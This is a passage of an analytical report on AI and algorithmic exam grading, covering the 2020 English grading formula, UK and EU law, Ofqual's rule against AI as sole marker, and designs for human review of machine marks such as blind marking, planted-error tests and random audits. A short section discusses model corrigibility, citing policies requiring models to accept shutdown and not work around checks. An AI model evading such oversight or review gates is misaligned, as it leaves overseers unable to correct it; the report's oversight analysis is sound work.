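The exam boards mostly reviewed results at too high a level to oversee individual grades in larger classes. Staff checked the results for each subject, looked at individual schools "where appropriate" and investigated results that seemed anomalous. Someone who examined an odd grade may have provided meaningful oversight of that grade, but the Office for Statistics Regulation later found that people had reviewed few individual results before release. The European authorities' test is whether a person with the power to change the decision considered the relevant data. By that test, most of the 2020 grades look automated.

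The SCHUFA ruling would have helped students who wanted to challenge this in court, but it came three years later. It would have been particularly useful against Ofqual's argument that the exam boards, not Ofqual, determined the grades, because the boards drew strongly on Ofqual's model.

Where the law authorised a solely automated decision, the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 required the organisation to notify each person affected, who then had a month to ask it to reconsider the decision or take a new one with human involvement. If the grades were solely automated, students would have had this right themselves, whereas Ofqual let only schools appeal. So many grades were lowered that the exam boards could have received hundreds of thousands of requests.

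The law gave students the right to a decision made by a person, but it didn't specify what evidence that person should use. A reviewer who again relied on the school's past results would probably have given the same grade.

Data protection law also requires fairness and accuracy, however much humans are involved in grading. Norway's data protection authority relied on both principles in its draft decision against the International Baccalaureate. Its objection to using earlier students' results would have applied even if a person had done the calculation. Ofqual considered its own use of data fair, partly because it had explained the process publicly, and wrote that individuals should not be "surprised by the processing". But a student can know that a formula will use their school's history and still receive an inaccurate result.

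### The UK's new test

The UK has since loosened its rule by replacing Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Previously, an organisation needed one of the listed exceptions to make a significant decision solely by machine. It can now generally do so if it provides safeguards, although stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

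The safeguards require the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. So data protection law no longer rules out a fully automated university grade in principle, but a student who receives one can demand that a person look at it.

The new Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. In its guidance, the UK's data protection regulator has long expected reviewers to play an active part, weigh the machine's recommendation and have the authority to reject it. A teacher who clicks "next" without reading the essay would struggle to meet that standard. A policy that requires human review may not be enough either, if the workload makes proper review impossible.

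If a model like the one used in 2020 were used again, people would argue again about whether teachers' rankings counted as meaningful human involvement. The wording about involvement in "taking" the decision seems to favour students, because teachers supplied their rankings before anyone calculated a grade. But ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, and in another emergency the government could try to use that power to settle the question in its own favour.

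The limits on using sensitive data would not have stopped Ofqual from using the model either, because it used data on health and ethnicity to test the model for bias, not to calculate students' grades.

The new safeguards would have given individual students a better way to challenge their grades than the 2020 appeals did, provided that the decisions counted as solely automated. But students could have used them only after results day, when universities were already filling places.

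### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual sets a stricter rule for school exams and the other qualifications it regulates. In September 2023, it told exam boards that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one of these boards, traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The rule also covers marking done by schools and colleges themselves.

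Ofqual's other reasons included the risk of bias and the difficulty of explaining how AI reaches a mark. Its view had changed little by January 2026, when Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for training markers and checking their work but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Its chief regulator wrote in Tes that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams.

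The rule does not ban all computer marking. Ofqual defines AI as technology that is both adaptive (able to go beyond the purpose it was designed for) and autonomous (able to make decisions without a person). A program that follows a marking scheme set entirely by experts doesn't count as AI. It is less clear whether the definition covers an engine that learned its weights from human-marked essays, since nobody wrote its marking rules by hand but its weights stay fixed and it cannot adapt once in use. Ofqual's concerns about bias and transparency would still apply to such an engine.

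The word "sole" is more open to interpretation. Ofqual requires human judgement in marking decisions, so a person who approves a mark without thinking about it arguably doesn't satisfy the rule. But the rule, as Ofqual has publicly explained it, doesn't specify whether the person must mark first or how much of the answer they must read. It does seem to rule out a system like the one in Texas, where the engine alone determines the final score for most essays.

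Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026 but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association for teachers of deaf children. The update covers how exam boards may use AI and how students' use of it affects assessment. Ofqual promised to enable safe innovation and growth, keep its rules proportionate and transparent, and continue managing the risks.

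People who want faster change welcomed the update's tone. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human marking is inconsistent too, and that regulation should not block progress. The association, a professional body for digital assessment, points to a project in which AI agreed with checked human marks more than 91 per cent of the time. It does not say what kinds of question these were, and 91 per cent would be impressive for essays but not for one-word answers. The project sent answers to people when the AI's confidence was low. If nobody marked the rest, this approach would not be allowed in England's regulated exams, however accurate it was.

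RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* says that some other countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's rules appear to permit. RM is adding AI marking to the assessment software it sells, so it has a commercial interest in wider adoption.

The sole-marker rule would not have applied to the 2020 model, because there was no student work to mark and a fixed statistical formula is not AI by Ofqual's definition. Ofqual also warns in the policy against confusing statistical modelling with AI. This distinction is reasonable for the predictions that help examiners set grade boundaries every year, but it means the rule offers no protection against another formula that sets grades without marking any work.

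A broader principle that Ofqual has decided to add to its general rules might be more useful. It would require exam boards to treat students fairly and base decisions on "appropriate evidence". Someone could argue that earlier students' results are not appropriate evidence of what a particular student can do. But Ofqual itself chose that evidence in 2020, and it would also enforce the principle.

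### Academic judgement at universities

Ofqual's rule does not cover university degrees, but universities in England and Wales have a different reason to keep people involved in grading. The law protects "academic judgement" from outside challenge. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns such a judgement. Courts have also refused to decide what mark or degree class a student deserves.

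Jim Dickinson's Wonkhe article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Students can't dispute that opinion, but they can dispute whether an expert formed one. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

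The OIA has considered a complaint from an MBA student who claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to an AI detection tool. It would be harder for a university to rely on the marker's account if its official process began with an AI mark, because the marker would have to explain what they had added to it.

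Dickinson doubts that a final human check solves the problem, since disagreeing with a number already on the page takes effort. He cites the experiment with Greek teachers to conclude that deference to AI works against students, but its result for overly generous marks was too imprecise to settle this. His argument about savings is stronger. If the savings depend on academics not thinking the work through again, achieving them means giving up what the law protects.

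This is still an argument about what might happen, not a ruling. Universities have long used computers to mark multiple-choice tests, where academics exercise their judgement by writing the questions and choosing the right answers. A university might similarly argue that its experts exercised judgement when they designed the marking criteria and tested the AI against them. That argument would be harder to defend for essays, because someone has to interpret the criteria afresh for each one.

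If the university lost the protection, it would more likely have to get an academic to mark the work properly than see the OIA or a judge mark it. An academic who marks the essay before seeing the machine's mark, and records the reasons, would have much less to fear from such a complaint.

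## What would make human oversight of grading effective?

An exam board could meet its legal duties on human oversight and still release wrong grades. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. For grading, this means comparing the errors left after people have checked the marks with the errors that would have remained without those checks. The number of marks staff reviewed doesn't show whether checking reduced errors.

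Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others study the results in bulk and change the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In a national exam, these jobs would fall roughly to the marker, the exam board and the regulator, who each see different things. A marker who reads one essay at a time can't notice that the software marks bilingual students two marks too low on average, and a regulator won't find a brilliant essay with a middling mark by looking at averages.

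### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they can change what happens, know enough to see what needs changing, are alert and free enough to act, and want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because they think it works through these four, by making a person more likely to notice a problem and use their power well.

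In exam grading, these conditions lead to roughly six practical requirements:

| | Marker | Exam board | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can replace the machine's mark | Can stop the software and have people re-mark answers | Can order a board to correct its results |
| Competence | Knows the subject and the machine's usual errors | Can test the software itself | Can judge the board's evidence |
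| Access | Sees the whole answer, the mark scheme and any reasons for the mark | Sees marks by question, student group and software version | Sees error rates and real scripts |
| Time | Can read the answer properly | Can re-mark before results day | Sees test results before the exam season |
| Independence | Judges the answer before seeing the machine's mark | Keeps checking separate from buying the software | Does not design the system it approves |
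| Motive to disagree | Loses nothing by changing a mark | Rewards staff for finding faults | Gains more from exposing a fault than from hiding it |

Overseers need real power to change grades. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A marker also has a pseudo-option if changing a mark requires a manager's approval that rarely arrives in time. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome.

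Gaube and colleagues, like Green, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an English awarding organisation, says that assessors remain "fully accountable" for their marks when they use AI, and must critically review its output. That is reasonable only if markers have time to read the work, as a college tutor with 20 portfolios and an afternoon to review them might.

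Boards could easily overlook whether markers have a motive to disagree with the machine. According to Sterz and colleagues, accountability can backfire if people have to file a report whenever they override the machine, because they may leave a doubtful mark alone to avoid the report. A board could prevent this by asking for the same short record whether the marker agrees or not. Conflicting roles are also a problem, since a manager who must deliver results in August has a reason not to find a serious fault in July. And when a system works well for a long time, reviewers can become less careful, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

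*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making reviewers' work more satisfying, so that they see their contribution as meaningful. An exam board might, for instance, tell markers when one of their corrections changed a student's grade.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, offers more concrete measures. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, rotation between tasks and authority to pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. The checklist is for self-assessment and doesn't report how well each measure works, but it does address working conditions. In grading, these include how many essays a marker has to check in an hour, which the system's supplier doesn't decide. The EU AI Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation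 bias largely leaves working conditions out. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises that duty for focusing on the companies that supply systems and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

### Marking first and marking twice

The simplest way to protect a marker's independence is to hide the machine's mark until the marker has entered their own. The marker can then compare the two and reconsider. The board should keep the first mark as well as the final one, or it won't be able to tell how often markers changed their marks towards the machine's.

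Having markers enter their own mark before they see the machine's costs as much as ordinary marking, because someone still reads every answer. Sterz and colleagues note that people also like a system less when it makes them think for themselves first. A marker in a hurry could enter a rough guess just to see the machine's mark, which would defeat the purpose.

Double marking goes further because the first marker never sees the machine's mark. A senior examiner looks at the answer only if the two marks differ by more than a set amount. Williamson lists this design in her working paper for Ofqual and considers it a useful way to monitor markers. Seeding tests examiners on only about 5 per cent of their work, and a machine's second mark would provide at least a rough check on the rest.

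It would also cost more than marking each answer once, though the marking would be better. If the marks for 10,000 essays differed too much in 15 per cent of cases, people would have to do 11,500 markings instead of 10,000.

Two matching marks can both be wrong, for instance if the marker and the machine both give too much credit for fluent prose. The OpRaise models gave first-class essays about 12 marks too few, so the marker and the machine would disagree on many of the best essays, which would then go to a senior examiner. That would be good, provided the senior examiner marked the essay afresh and didn't split the difference. Williamson adds that the board would have to monitor whether disagreements affect some groups of students more than others.

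### Referral by machine confidence

Texas already has people score answers when its engine has low confidence in its own score. This can save a lot of human marking, but for it to work well, the confidence scores should be calibrated. For example, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) explains that marks with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct 80 per cent of the time. In its tests on science answers, asking a language model how confident it was worked better than methods that sampled its output repeatedly.

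The board then needs a cut-off. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research that set one using a development dataset. In an exam, people would mark a batch of answers, and the board would raise the cut-off until the software made few enough errors on the answers it kept.

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested referral on three collections of short answers. The software marked 35 to 65 per cent of the answers itself with a kappa of at least 0.80, which the researchers regard as expert quality. Its kappa was 0.35 lower on the answers it would have sent to people, so the confidence scores separated easier cases from harder ones.

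The saving could be large, but these were short answers, and essays can be wrong in many more ways. Williamson also cites research that recommends testing marking software on the questions in each new exam. Boards in England rarely reuse questions, so they would have to pay people to mark some of the live scripts before the software could start.

If people mark only the answers the software is unsure about, they never see the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose the software marks 6,000 of 10,000 answers itself and gets 3 per cent of those wrong. That leaves 180 wrong marks, however well people mark the other 4,000. Confidence scores can also be right on average but wrong for a small group. For example, an unusual dialect might make the software less accurate without making it less confident. A board therefore has to check some of the confident marks at random, as Texas does.

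Williamson also raises a fairness problem. People and software don't apply a mark scheme in exactly the same way, so two students who wrote equally good essays could get different marks because only one essay was referred to a human marker.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

If reviewers see the machine's marks, a board can test the reviewers by planting errors. Senior examiners would take real answers, agree the right marks, and attach a wrong machine mark to some answers and the right one to others. Reviewers would get these answers without being told they were a test. This adapts the seeding that boards already use, but tests whether reviewers can resist a wrong suggestion.

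The results would show the board what share of wrong marks reviewers correct and what share of right marks they make wrong, which together determine whether review does more good than harm. The correctly marked answers are necessary because, without them, a reviewer who changed every mark would seem to have caught every error. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare.

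The EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't harm reviewers' performance or affect anyone's real decision, so the board must keep planted marks out of students' results. The board also has to pay senior examiners to prepare the answers. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer corrects 15 of 20 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent, so a short test is more useful for judging a whole team than for ranking its members.

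The test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Almost anyone would question a 2 for an essay worth 18. A more useful test would copy errors the software is known to make, such as giving an outstanding essay a mark in the low 60s.

### What a random audit can find

In a random audit, people mark a random selection of answers without seeing the machine's marks, then compare the two. Suppose that a share $p$ of the machine's marks is wrong and the auditors check $n$ scripts, with one machine mark on each. The chance that a single script is correctly marked is $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ are is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore:

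$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance of meeting an error when 1 per cent of marks are wrong, $0.99^n$ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The auditors need 299 scripts. That assumes they recognise every error they meet, which is optimistic for essays. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Scripts needed if auditors recognise every error | Scripts needed if they recognise half |
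|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If auditors check 299 scripts and find no errors, that is good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But on England's 17 million scripts, a rate just below that would still mean almost 170,000 wrongly marked scripts. Finding one error doesn't show how common errors are. Even if auditors found ten errors in 1,000 scripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

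Small groups are much harder to protect. Suppose that 1 per cent of students write in an unusual way, perhaps because their first language is a sign language, and that the software misgrades 10 per cent of their scripts but only 1 per cent of everyone else's. A random sample of 1,000 scripts would include, on average, ten from this group, one of them misgraded. The chance of including none of the group's errors is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. The group's higher error rate would raise the overall rate only from 1 to 1.09 per cent, a difference that an audit of this size could not detect.

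Looking at the group's ten scripts separately wouldn't help much. Even if all ten were correctly marked, the group's true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate the chance of ten correct marks is about 5 per cent ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). A single error could easily be bad luck, since there is nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one error in ten scripts even when the rate is only 1 per cent.

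The solution is to sample the group deliberately. If the group's error rate was 1 per cent, a sample of 299 of its scripts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. An ordinary random sample would need about 29,900 scripts to include that many from the group. But the board has to think of the group beforehand, know which students belong to it, and keep this from the auditors. If the board tests many groups, a few will look badly treated by chance, so it should check those groups again with fresh scripts.

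The number of scripts sampled matters more than the percentage. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate. In an exam with 500,000 scripts, a 10 per cent sample would include about 500 from a group that makes up 1 per cent of students. In an exam with 2,000 scripts, it would include about two.

### When one appeal affects everyone

In January 2026, Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs why he objected to using AI as the sole marker. He was worried about errors and about what happens after students get their results (House of Commons Education Committee, transcript of *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation*, 2026).

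He thought students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, which is difficult if it came from "an impenetrable black box". A language model can write a reason for any mark, but Williamson cites research warning that such reasons may not reflect how the model produced the mark, and may even disguise a bias. A board could instead have an examiner justify the mark from the answer and the mark scheme. This would give the student a reason for the final mark, but it wouldn't explain what the software did.

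Bauckham also thought that students who believe their mark is wrong should be able to ask a different person to look at their work. Under England's current rule, any defensible mark stands, out of deference to the first examiner's judgement. If software had marked the work and no examiner had judged it, there would be a good case for marking it afresh.

His hardest question was whether, if a reviewer finds that the AI was wrong about one student, its marks for all the other students are wrong too, even if they haven't asked for a review. When a human examiner proves unreliable, the board can re-mark that examiner's scripts. In summer 2025, England had about 230 scripts for each examiner contract, but a single model could have marked every script in a subject.

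An exam board could treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. It would record the question, the type of answer, the software version and the likely cause. If the software had rejected a correct but unusual method in physics, the board would search for other answers that used the method and have people re-mark them, whether or not those students had appealed. If several appeals on one question succeeded and the cause was unclear, the board would audit a random sample of answers to that question. It would have to decide beforehand how many errors in the sample would lead it to re-mark all the answers, because it would be under pressure in August to avoid doing so.

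Even when the board finds the cause, Williamson sees a difficulty in having people re-mark only the affected essays, because they will apply slightly different criteria from those the software applied to the rest. The board would also have to keep examiners available in August and decide what to do about marks that turned out to be too high.

Appeals also can't be the only way to detect errors. Students rarely complain about a mark that is too high, and schools with little money or staff may request fewer reviews. In Ireland in 2020, the appeals process didn't find the coding errors that had lowered thousands of grades. Random audits can find errors that nobody has complained about.

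### Is human marking a fair standard?

The e-Assessment Association argues that critics compare AI with an ideal that human marking has never met. Examiners get tired, disagree with one another and gradually become stricter or more generous, so exam boards use double marking, moderation and statistical checks. The association therefore thinks AI should be judged by whether it can make marking more accurate, consistent and fair when boards use it within such processes. It regards human oversight as part of using AI responsibly rather than a reason to avoid it.

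Its main example is the referral project with more than 91 per cent agreement, which covered tens of thousands of answers and recorded every decision so that people could examine it later.

This is a strong argument in subjects like history, where examiners match the senior examiners' grade little more than half the time. Williamson describes a similar argument about explanations from Zerilli and colleagues, who say that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, so it is unfair to demand more from AI. In her account, the philosopher Maclure replies that this compares AI with a person thinking alone. Important human decisions are usually made within institutions designed to make up for individuals' weaknesses. Examiners, for example, train together, use a shared mark scheme and have their work checked. Maclure concludes that the limits of human reasoning don't justify being lenient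 with AI.

The e-Assessment Association could accept much of this, since it wants AI to work within the same kinds of checks. But those checks are better at catching human errors. An examiner who is much too harsh stands out from the others, but if one program marks everything, there is no other marker to compare it with. Boards would have to look for errors by question, type of answer and student group, as well as by marker.

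The association's 91 per cent also doesn't show how many of the software's disagreements with the checked marks were among the answers referred to people, which is the most useful information about a referral system. If the software disagreed on 9 per cent of 50,000 answers, the resulting 4,500 disagreements would matter little if nearly all were among the referred answers, but a great deal if most were not. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), Ofqual says the case for AI marking needs evidence from each context, because marking maths is very different from marking English.

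Marking also gives people the experience they need to check a machine's marks. Williamson warns that if AI replaced large numbers of examiners, fewer teachers would learn to mark to a national standard, and boards would have fewer people able to step in when the software failed. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well reviewers make decisions without the system. An exam board could do this by having people mark a share of each year's scripts without machine marks, which would also provide the scripts it needs for its random audit.

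## What follows for general-purpose models used as graders?

An exam board can plant errors, re-mark samples and audit thousands of scripts. A teacher who pastes 30 essays into a chatbot and copies the marks into a gradebook can do hardly any of this. Probably nobody has tested the chatbot on that assignment. The only record is the chat history in the teacher's account, which the teacher may delete. If the company changes the model between one class's essays and the next, the teacher is unlikely to notice. A student who doubts the mark can usually complain only to the same teacher, and may not know that the teacher used a chatbot. If the teacher pastes all the essays into one conversation, earlier essays can also affect later marks.

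This may not matter much for homework, since the teacher knows the students and can correct a mark the next morning. It matters more when the marks count towards a certificate or a university place.

### How common is it?

Surveys suggest that a little under one teacher in ten uses AI for marking. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 American school teachers in April and May and found that 62 per cent had used AI for work. Of those, 15 per cent had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9 per cent of all the teachers polled. The OECD found that about a third of teachers in its international survey used AI for work in 2024. A quarter of those used it to assess or mark students' work, or about 8 per cent of all the teachers surveyed.

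The similar totals don't show that use has stayed the same, because the countries and questions differed and the Ipsos figure comes from only about 50 people. Marking seems to be one of the less popular uses. It came last among the uses Euronews (2025) listed, at 26 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for helping students practise new skills.

Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58 per cent of the 2,069 American public school teachers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 had received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had received some, 36 per cent said it encouraged them to use AI for grading and 10 per cent said it discouraged them. In the Ipsos poll, 44 per cent of teachers said their school provided them with AI software, but only 23 per cent said their school had a formal policy on how teachers use AI.

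A 2025 Anthropic report gives some indication of how much marking university educators delegate to AI. Anthropic used software to classify about 74,000 of the educators' conversations with its Claude models, and about 7 per cent of them (some 5,200) concerned assessing students. The software classed 48.9 per cent of grading-related conversations as mostly automation, meaning that the user delegated the task instead of working through it with Claude.

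That figure is hard to interpret because the category also included keeping student records, and Anthropic could not tell how many of the marks reached students. Its filter also kept only about 1.5 per cent of the conversations from university email addresses. Anthropic separately surveyed 22 academics at Northeastern University, all early adopters of AI, who thought grading was the task AI did worst. Some academics may therefore be delegating a task that even early adopters think AI does badly.

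Instructors have an obvious reason to grade with general-purpose models. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words on each handles 85,000 words, about the length of a novel. He adds that companies now advertise AI grading tools inside the teaching software that universities already use, so an instructor may not even need to paste essays into a separate tool.

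### What the model companies require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require human involvement in some important automated decisions, but only Anthropic sets out which kinds of grading this covers.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was still the current version on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

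| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading covered | Exams and assessments that decide admission, graduation, a licence or a certificate, except multiple choice | High-stakes decisions in education | Not mentioned, though the list of high-risk areas is only a set of examples |
| Who must be involved | A qualified person who can change the result | A human reviewer, not described further | A human supervisor, not described further |
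| Must the student be told? | Yes | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Anthropic requires the reviewer to have the training or experience to judge the output in that field and to "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic waives this review for a few decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for grades, so even a generous mark needs it. Google's rule covers only decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights, so it would probably not apply to a mark that was too high.

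An ordinary homework essay falls outside Anthropic's rule. An essay worth a tenth of a final grade is harder to classify, because it counts toward graduation but doesn't decide it alone. A teacher might argue that the chatbot's mark was only internal analysis, which the rule excludes, but that argument is weak if the mark goes straight into the gradebook. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, makes the customer responsible for judging where human review is appropriate.

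All three companies look for misuse. Anthropic can warn users, slow down or limit their access, or close their accounts, and OpenAI can also withdraw access. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses both automated detection and human review, and may impose restrictions for repeated violations.

But a company that monitors its chatbot can see what a teacher types, not whether the teacher has read the essay. A careful examiner and one who copies every mark could send identical prompts. The penalties also do little for students. OpenAI and Google let users appeal a loss of access, but students can't use those appeals to contest a mark. Anyone can report a biased or inaccurate answer to Anthropic, but Anthropic has no power over a school's grades. These policies may lead a conscientious school to set up a proper review, but they provide almost no way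 to check whether it happens.

### Who is responsible under EU law?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, must also evaluate and secure those models and report incidents.

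Under Article 53, the developer must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the technical means of building it into other software, but not a test of how well it marks essays. A teacher who opens a chatbot has no right to this information, because the duty covers only firms that build the model into a product.

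The finished product also has a provider. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that this provider can be a different company from the model's developer, with separate duties. If a software firm sells a marking tool built on Claude, the firm is the tool's provider and the school that uses it is the deployer. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and provides the chatbot.

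Responsibility can also move. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, gives three ways in which a school or software firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
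- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A university that puts its own logo on a bought-in marking tool could become a provider in the first way. The third way matters most for chatbots, because the result depends on what their makers say about grading. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar.

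Anthropic's policy permits exam grading if a qualified person reviews it, so under the European Commission's draft guidelines Claude would probably count as a high-risk system, with Anthropic as its provider and the school as its deployer. The review requirement would not change this. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* points out that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

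Suppose instead that a company clearly and consistently ruled out exam grading, and a school used its chatbot for that anyway. The school would have changed the chatbot's purpose and would take on the provider's duties, which are the heaviest. Normally the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the company owes no such help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, so the school would have to meet those duties while knowing less about the chatbot than the company does.

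The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify whether one teacher's prompt is enough to change a chatbot's intended purpose. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

### Correcting a mark and correcting a model

In grading, human oversight usually means that people review a decision made with a model. AI developers often use the phrase to mean people's ability to correct or stop the model itself.

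Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, mainly concerns this second meaning. It generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, because a model may have learned flawed values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, would require its models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

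A model can meet both standards and still give a mark of 64 to an essay that deserves a first. Nobody will stop it, because nobody knows the mark is wrong. England's 2020 grading formula was as easy to control as any software, but Ofqual still released the grades it produced.

Obedience can even cause the errors, as it did when models followed Habibullah and colleagues' instruction to withhold partial credit.

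Being able to overrule a chatbot's grades doesn't let teachers change how it grades. A teacher who raises a 64 to a 75 helps one student, but the chatbot will probably give the next similar essay a 64 too. Only the company can change the model, and it may never hear about the correction.

The two kinds of oversight help each other a little. If a school's software requires a teacher to confirm a grade before the model records it, a model that follows Microsoft's draft would wait for that confirmation and not try to get around the requirement. But the teacher could still confirm the grade without reading the essay.

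### Which new duties would help?

One proposal is to require testing for each use. The gap between the OpRaise models' results at Cambridge and at Manchester Metropolitan strongly supports this, because a good result in one place is little evidence of how a model will perform in another.

The teacher with 30 essays has too few to do this testing alone. If the chatbot agreed with the teacher's grade on 18 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 41 to 77 per cent. A software firm, an exam board or a group of schools would have to run the test and report errors separately for the strongest and weakest students, and for different groups of students, because good averages can hide serious errors, as they did in England in 2020.

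Notice of version changes would be comparatively easy to provide. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think tank report, stresses that AI systems change frequently and that the law has to cover their whole life. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that, under the Commission's draft, developers would have to update their documentation for each new version. But an exam board can't tell from updated documentation whether the new version marks more harshly.

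The board could check whether each new version of the model marks differently by keeping a set of answers with agreed marks and running the version on it. Suppose the set contains 200 essays, and the differences between the old and new versions' marks have a standard deviation of 5. The average difference would then be accurate to within about 0.7 marks, which is enough to detect a general shift but not a change that affects only a few unusual essays. The board would need notice of a new version early enough to run the test, and preferably a promise that the version would stay the same until marking had finished.

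A board might prefer to train its own scoring engine on the model's marks, because it could keep that engine unchanged for as long as it wanted. Anthropic forbids such training without its permission. OpenAI forbids using its output to train models intended as substitutes for its own, and it isn't obvious whether a marking engine would count.

Logs make errors easier to repair. Ireland's education department could correct its 2020 grades within two weeks because it still had the data and code to rerun the calculation. With a chatbot, a useful log would include the essay, the whole conversation, the model version, the chatbot's mark and the teacher's final mark. If a student later won an appeal, the school could look for other students affected by the same mistake.

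Rerunning a language model is less reliable than rerunning a formula. The mark may differ on a second run, and its developer may have withdrawn the version that marked the essay by the time a student appeals. Logs of students' essays also need protection, which is harder if they are scattered across teachers' personal accounts.

Providers could also be required to state how uncertain a mark is, which the exam regulators did not fully do for the 2020 grades. A model's own confidence has been useful for short answers, but essays are a harder test, and a measured error rate would be more trustworthy. A lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan would learn more from "the average gap from our examiners is about 8 marks" than from a chatbot's statement that it is fairly sure. However, Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that such a warning would solve only part of the problem.

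Limits on using AI as the sole marker share a weakness with the companies' policies, because under both the reviewer can see the machine's mark before giving their own, as the Greek teachers did. Requiring the reviewer to mark first would be worth the extra work for a grade that decides graduation, but not for weekly homework.

But schools can't always tell in advance which marks will matter. In 2020, teachers in England based their estimates partly on classwork and mock exams that students had not expected to count, and those estimates became most students' final grades. If exams were cancelled again, a chatbot's homework marks could be used as evidence for final grades. Schools therefore have good reason to keep at least a simple record of which marks came from AI, even when the stakes seem low.

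### The objection that providers cannot know every use

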